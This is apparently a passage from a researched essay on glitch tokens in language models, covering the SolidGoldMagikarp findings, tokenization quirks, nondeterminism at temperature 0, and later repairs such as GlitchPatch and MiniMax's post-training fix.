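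Rumbelow and Watkins found no sign of the pattern in GPT-2 or GPT-J. They concluded that it had to do with GPT-3's embeddings, where ' newcom' might have a "privileged" position, but they had no access to those embeddings. Instruction training, which GPT-2 and GPT-J lacked, could also have made ' newcom' a common response. Testing the original GPT-3 model without instruction training would have helped to separate the two explanations.

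### Quotation marks and spaces

One commenter noticed that ChatGPT repeated some of the strings correctly when they weren't in quotation marks. Watkins explained that the marks change the tokens. Directly after a quotation mark, 'rawdownload' is a single token, number 30905. In running text it follows a space, so the tokenizer splits it into two ordinary tokens, ' raw' and 'download', and the prompt doesn't test the glitch token.

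Tokens that begin with a space, such as ' SolidGoldMagikarp', appear intact in running text, but inside quotation marks one has to add the space. Without it, the tokenizer produces 'Solid' and 'GoldMagikarp', and the second is also a glitch token.

Land and Bartolo had a related problem, because models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even when repeating normal tokens. An exact string comparison counts this as a failure. In some of their password tests, they therefore put other text before the token.

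Tokenization doesn't explain all the effects of punctuation. Watkins reported that changing single quotation marks to double ones often gave an entirely different completion, even at temperature 0. One of the twelve published requests opens with a single mark and closes with a double one. The request that produced ' Dragonbound' also had a stray quotation mark. Rumbelow and Watkins got a much less interesting answer without it. Anyone trying to reproduce a completion has to copy the prompt exactly, including its mistakes.

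### Different answers at temperature 0

Even an exact copy of the prompt may not reproduce a result. Given ' guiActiveUn' at temperature 0, davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half, although the same prompt should always give the same answer at that setting.

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the answers varied because of floating-point error, the rounding that results from storing numbers with limited precision. They suggested that glitch tokens leave several possible continuations with almost equal scores, so a tiny error can change which is highest. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary prompts also give varying answers at temperature 0.

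Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) supports both points. In its experiment, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

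Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Identical runs would still match if the computer always added in the same order, but a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab used calculations whose order doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

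Small errors change the answer only if the leading tokens have close probabilities. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two runs of the same prompt. In one, "know" led "have" by 49.75 per cent to 43.91, and in the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that a token's probability varies noticeably between runs when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1.

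Rumbelow and Watkins were probably right about rounding and near-ties, though their explanation left out the role of batches. It is less certain that glitch tokens make near-ties more common. The two answers for ' guiActiveUn' came up equally often and differ from the third word on, while the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens and then split 992 to 8. That fits their guess, but it's one example from each of two very different models.

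Deterministic inference is still uncommon. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that it slows servers considerably and that people use it mainly for debugging and verification. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that results can still differ between types of graphics processor.

It is therefore better to run each prompt many times and report how often each answer occurs. Rumbelow and Watkins rarely ran a prompt more than 15 times. If the runs are independent, an answer with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each run has a 46 per cent chance (0.95¹⁵) of never appearing in 15 runs. A model that sometimes repeats a token correctly could therefore easily seem unable to repeat it. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins acknowledged that he had "wrongly concluded" that GPT-3 was incapable of repeating '?????-?????-'.

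### Reading meaning into the answers

Some commenters looked for a hidden message in the tokens. Wil Roberts gave a list of them to text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model. Roberts described the list as a coded language that something had invented to express its state and aims, and asked for a sentence in which the inventor described itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being" and then described distributing its code across the universe. Roberts found this unsettling, but also suspected pareidolia, the tendency to see patterns in random shapes.

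Another commenter suggested replacing the glitch tokens with random strings or ordinary tokens. Roberts tried the prompt with no list, and the model's output was "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The description of a mysterious inventor was enough to produce the grandiose tone.

This control applies only to Roberts's prompt. It doesn't explain why requests for stories about ' petertodd' so often produced gods, particularly ' Leilan', since those requests mentioned neither. But even a recurring theme may be unrelated to a string's origin. When Roberts asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with ' attRot', a variable from Kerbal Space Program, the answers were about mythology and deities.

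Rumbelow and Watkins's own examples from GPT2-xl need a similar control. When asked to repeat glitch tokens, the model sometimes produced lines such as "I am the Lord your God" or "I am a dragon", often in a loop. GPT2-xl wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it might do the same when asked to repeat "table". The second post gives no completions for ordinary words in those requests, so readers can't tell how much the glitch tokens contributed.

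## Fixing glitch tokens and checking the fix

### The change to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's responses to glitch tokens changed while Rumbelow and Watkins were still testing it. Its response to ' Smartstocks' had already changed twice. By 14 February 2023, eight days after the second post, ChatGPT was repeating the tokens normally. When a reader asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, Watkins replied that the company seemed to have patched ChatGPT overnight. The GPT-3 models in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models, were still "just as glitchy".

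Watkins inferred the patch from ChatGPT's behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced or explained it. Users would have seen the same improvement whether OpenAI had trained the model further, put a filter in front of it or connected ChatGPT to a different model.

A new tokenizer would also have had this effect. A commenter under the second post pointed out that OpenAI had recently published cl100k_base, a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. According to Land and Bartolo, it is used by GPT-4 and by GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT. This vocabulary splits ' SolidGoldMagikarp' into several ordinary tokens. It's only a guess that OpenAI switched ChatGPT to it that week, but a switch would explain why the old glitch tokens stopped causing glitches at the same time in ChatGPT and not in the Playground, where the older models kept the older vocabulary.

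Even models with the same vocabulary gave different answers. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from four days before the second post, one user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute" for ' SolidGoldMagikarp', while text-davinci-002 reliably gave "disperse". The user had been using such answers to work out which instruction-following models came from which base model. By the same logic, a new answer from ChatGPT could simply mean that it was running on a new model.

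To show that OpenAI had repaired a particular model, someone would have to test it before and after the fix, on the whole vocabulary and with several runs per prompt. This is no longer possible for davinci-instruct-beta because OpenAI shut down its GPT-3 models in early January 2024, as Watkins reported in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*. The results that Rumbelow and Watkins published are now the main evidence of the strangest completions.

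### New vocabularies, new glitch tokens

The commenter who corrected Rumbelow and Watkins about GPT-4's vocabulary, cl100k_base, suggested that OpenAI had changed the vocabulary partly to improve arithmetic, since the new one has a token for every string of one, two or three digits.

The new vocabulary also had glitch tokens, such as ' ForCanBeConverted', 'useRalative' and '$PostalCodesNL'. Its tokens can start with many punctuation marks as well as with a space. Land and Bartolo think this made some of them rarer in training, because a space before a string that starts with punctuation changes how the tokenizer splits it. When OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o got a glitch token wrong, they sometimes failed to distinguish their answer from the original string, and sometimes started repeating themselves.

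OpenAI changed the vocabulary again for GPT-4o, to o200k, which has about 200,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in it too, including several that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. According to their model card, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use an extended version of o200k with 201,088 tokens.

Anyone can download gpt-oss, so researchers could use it to find suspicious tokens and then try them on a closed model, as Rumbelow and Watkins had done with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Finke (2025) did this with GPT-5 in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Finke also asked three GPT-5 models and two gpt-oss models to translate about 50 Chinese tokens, mostly from gambling and adult websites, four times each. For eleven of the tokens,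 none of the five models ever gave a correct translation, while Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, always did.

Finke's Chinese tokens had unusually long embeddings, whereas neglected tokens in a model like GPT-J have short ones. Finke concluded that the models had seen at least some of these phrases in training, since they could translate them. A commenter objected that the length of an embedding depends on many factors, which only controlled experiments could separate. So it isn't clear that the failures in GPT-5 and gpt-oss have quite the same cause as those of 2023.

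Chinese and American open-weight models have glitch tokens too. Besides the DeepSeek-V3 and R1 examples that Willison relayed in 2025, Tang and colleagues counted how many tokens each of ten models failed to repeat exactly. These are five of them:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens not repeated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 7.9% |
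| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |

Most of these tokens are probably very different from ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. The test requires every byte to match, so even a dropped leading space counts as a failure. In Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama-3.1-8B's, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 of the 2,540 most suspicious tokens as under-trained.

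Tang and colleagues also cite user reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report is about endless repetition, which can have causes other than a glitch token.

### Filtering the input

A company that finds glitch tokens in a finished model can try to filter them out of its input. Deleting the strings would lose part of the user's text, but a filter can instead keep the text and change how the tokenizer splits it. Some ChatGPT users changed the split by accident when they left out the quotation marks around 'rawdownload'.

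The obvious way to fix glitch tokens deliberately is to delete the merges that create them. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, and it repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 ordinary ones. The ordinary tokens broke because byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing the merge for 'rastructure' also stopped the tokenizer from producing 'Infrastructure'.

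Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer alone. Once the tokenizer has split the text, a lookup table replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens for the same bytes. To build the table, the program shortlists up to eight sequences for each glitch token, discards any that fail a basic check, and scores the rest on twelve test prompts:

U = F/12 − 2R/m − 0.02A/8

F is the number of prompts that failed with the glitch token and now succeed, m is the number that succeeded before, R is the number of those that now fail, and A is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passed four of twelve prompts with the original token, and a three-token replacement fixes six of the eight failures but breaks one of the four successes. Then U = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005. The program accepts a replacement only if its score is above 0.05, so it rejects this one. The best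 sequence must also pass four more prompts before it enters the table.

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that alter the model itself. The repair rates below are averages over ten models, and the last column is a total out of about 1.6 million ordinary tokens.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Ordinary tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | internal activations | 24.6% | 382 |
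| GlitchEdit | embeddings of the glitch tokens | 58.4% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | adds a small trained component | 70.7% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | how the input is split | 85.1% | 0 |

The zero follows from the design, because text without a listed glitch token reaches the model unchanged. The repair rate is less impressive in practical tasks. When five of the models had to copy text containing glitch tokens, GlitchPatch raised their accuracy from 39.5 to 65.7 per cent.

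Some tokens have no substitute, because no combination of ordinary tokens gives the same bytes. In Qwen3.8-27B, these make up 5 per cent of the glitch tokens. The table also works for only one version of one model, so the company has to rebuild it after any retraining.

### Further training

Filtering the input can't help when the troublesome token belongs in the answer but isn't in the question. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes such a case in *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?* (2026). Its M2 model had learned facts about the singer Ma Jiaqi, whose given name, 嘉祺, is a single token. But when asked who led his band, the model couldn't produce his name.

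MiniMax first suspected that the token had been missing from the model's original training, much as in the 2023 explanation. But its input embedding had a normal length and lay close to those of other celebrities' names. The model could also complete the name before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fewer than five post-training examples contained the token. Its input embedding barely changed during that stage, so the model could still understand the name. But its row in the output matrix changed more than almost any other, as expected for a token that is almost never the correct answer, and the model lost the ability to write the name.

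To fix this, MiniMax added about 500 conversations to the post-training data. In each one, the user asks the model to repeat a shuffled list of about 8,000 tokens, and the answer is an exact copy. The vocabulary of 200,064 tokens fills about 25 such lists, so each token appears in about 20 of the answers. With this addition, the model named the singer.

The repair also affected far more than one name. Without the extra conversations, 9,805 rows of the output matrix had a cosine similarity below 0.95 to their values before post-training, compared with none when the conversations were included. The share of answers to a Japanese question about New Year's gifts that contained stray Russian characters fell from 47 to 1 per cent. The share of Korean answers containing Chinese characters fell only from 49 to 38 per cent, which MiniMax attributes to mixed-language training samples.

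The unrepaired model could introduce Ma Jiaqi when the question included the name, presumably because it could copy the name from the question. A repetition test might therefore have missed the problem with this token. A proper check of a repair also includes questions whose answer is the token.

Untrained tokens can disrupt training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes new markers for the parts of a conversation, whose embeddings kept their random starting values until a late stage of training. These markers made training unstable in the larger model but not in the smaller one. The developers solved this by setting each marker's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of its pieces, then training only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps before training the whole network.

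Other proposals try to help rare tokens throughout training. In *Stop Jostling*, Turumtaev (2026) uses a threshold to limit how much training marginalizes rare tokens, and reports better results in a small character-level model. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues criticize how models look up a token's identity once, at the input, and then discard it, which they think especially harms rare tokens. Neither approach gives a model anything to learn from if a token never occurs in the training text.

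### Matching the tokenizer to the training text

If the 2023 explanation is right, a model whose tokenizer was built from its own training text should have few untrained tokens. Land and Bartolo's counts allow two fairly clean comparisons that test this.

| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 of 993 |
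| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 175 of 993 |

EleutherAI trained the first three models on the Pile, a public collection of text, and also built GPT-NeoX's tokenizer from it. GPT-J and Pythia are about the same size, so their tokenizers are the most obvious difference between them. OLMo has the same tokenizer as Pythia but was trained on different text, and its count is more than ten times as high. The same token can be under-trained in one model and not in another, as ' SolidGoldMagikarp' was in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

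Besides the match between tokenizer and text, model size also seems to affect how many tokens fail. Google's Gemma 2B and 7B share a tokenizer, yet 3,161 tokens failed in the smaller model and 800 in the larger. The pattern was the same with Cohere's Command R (306) and the larger Command R+ (75). The larger models may have learned more from the few examples they saw.

Even a tokenizer built from suitable text can end up with useless tokens, because byte-pair encoding counts occurrences regardless of their source. In the tokenizer data for StarCoder2, an open model for program code, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that repeats a run of dummy Latin as a variable name. Another file, with solutions to a word game, produced tokens in Swiss German dialect. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much one document can contribute to a merge. *From Where Words Come* uses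 a similar idea in Source-Attributed BPE, which considers the source of each string and skips some merges. This substantially reduced the number of under-trained tokens in tokenizers for code.

Land and Bartolo also recommend cleaning text the same way for the tokenizer, model training and users' prompts, and checking a small trial model for under-trained tokens before training the full one. This is probably the best remedy for a new model, but it comes too late for one already in use.

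On 26 May 2026, Backlist, a site that ranks posts from X, listed an announcement by Fern (2026), who claimed to have "solved the SolidGoldMagikarp stability problem" a little over two years earlier. Fern was now releasing the work as a way to regularize training, which generally means adding constraints that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Fern promises details, but the announcement's opening lines name no model, method or result, so they contain nothing to compare with the figures above.

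### Was the discovery important?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, praised Rumbelow and Watkins for finding out how models break. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought the causes were uninteresting and perhaps already well understood.

Krueger had a point about the causes. The Redwood researcher had guessed most of the explanation in 2021, and researchers now treat it as settled. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), a paper on unwanted vocabulary in language models, cites Rumbelow and Watkins in attributing glitch tokens to the mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The comparison of GPT-J, Pythia and OLMo supports that view.

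But knowing the cause didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI introduced the vocabulary with the lottery advertisements in 2024, more than a year after the posts. MiniMax's model had a similar symptom with a different cause, which the company found only because it investigated after users noticed that the model couldn't say a singer's name. The same investigation explained why Russian characters appeared in the model's Japanese answers, which users had already reported but nobody had traced. This is a good argument for Yudkowsky's side, since investigating the odd failure with one name led to a fix for a much more common fault.
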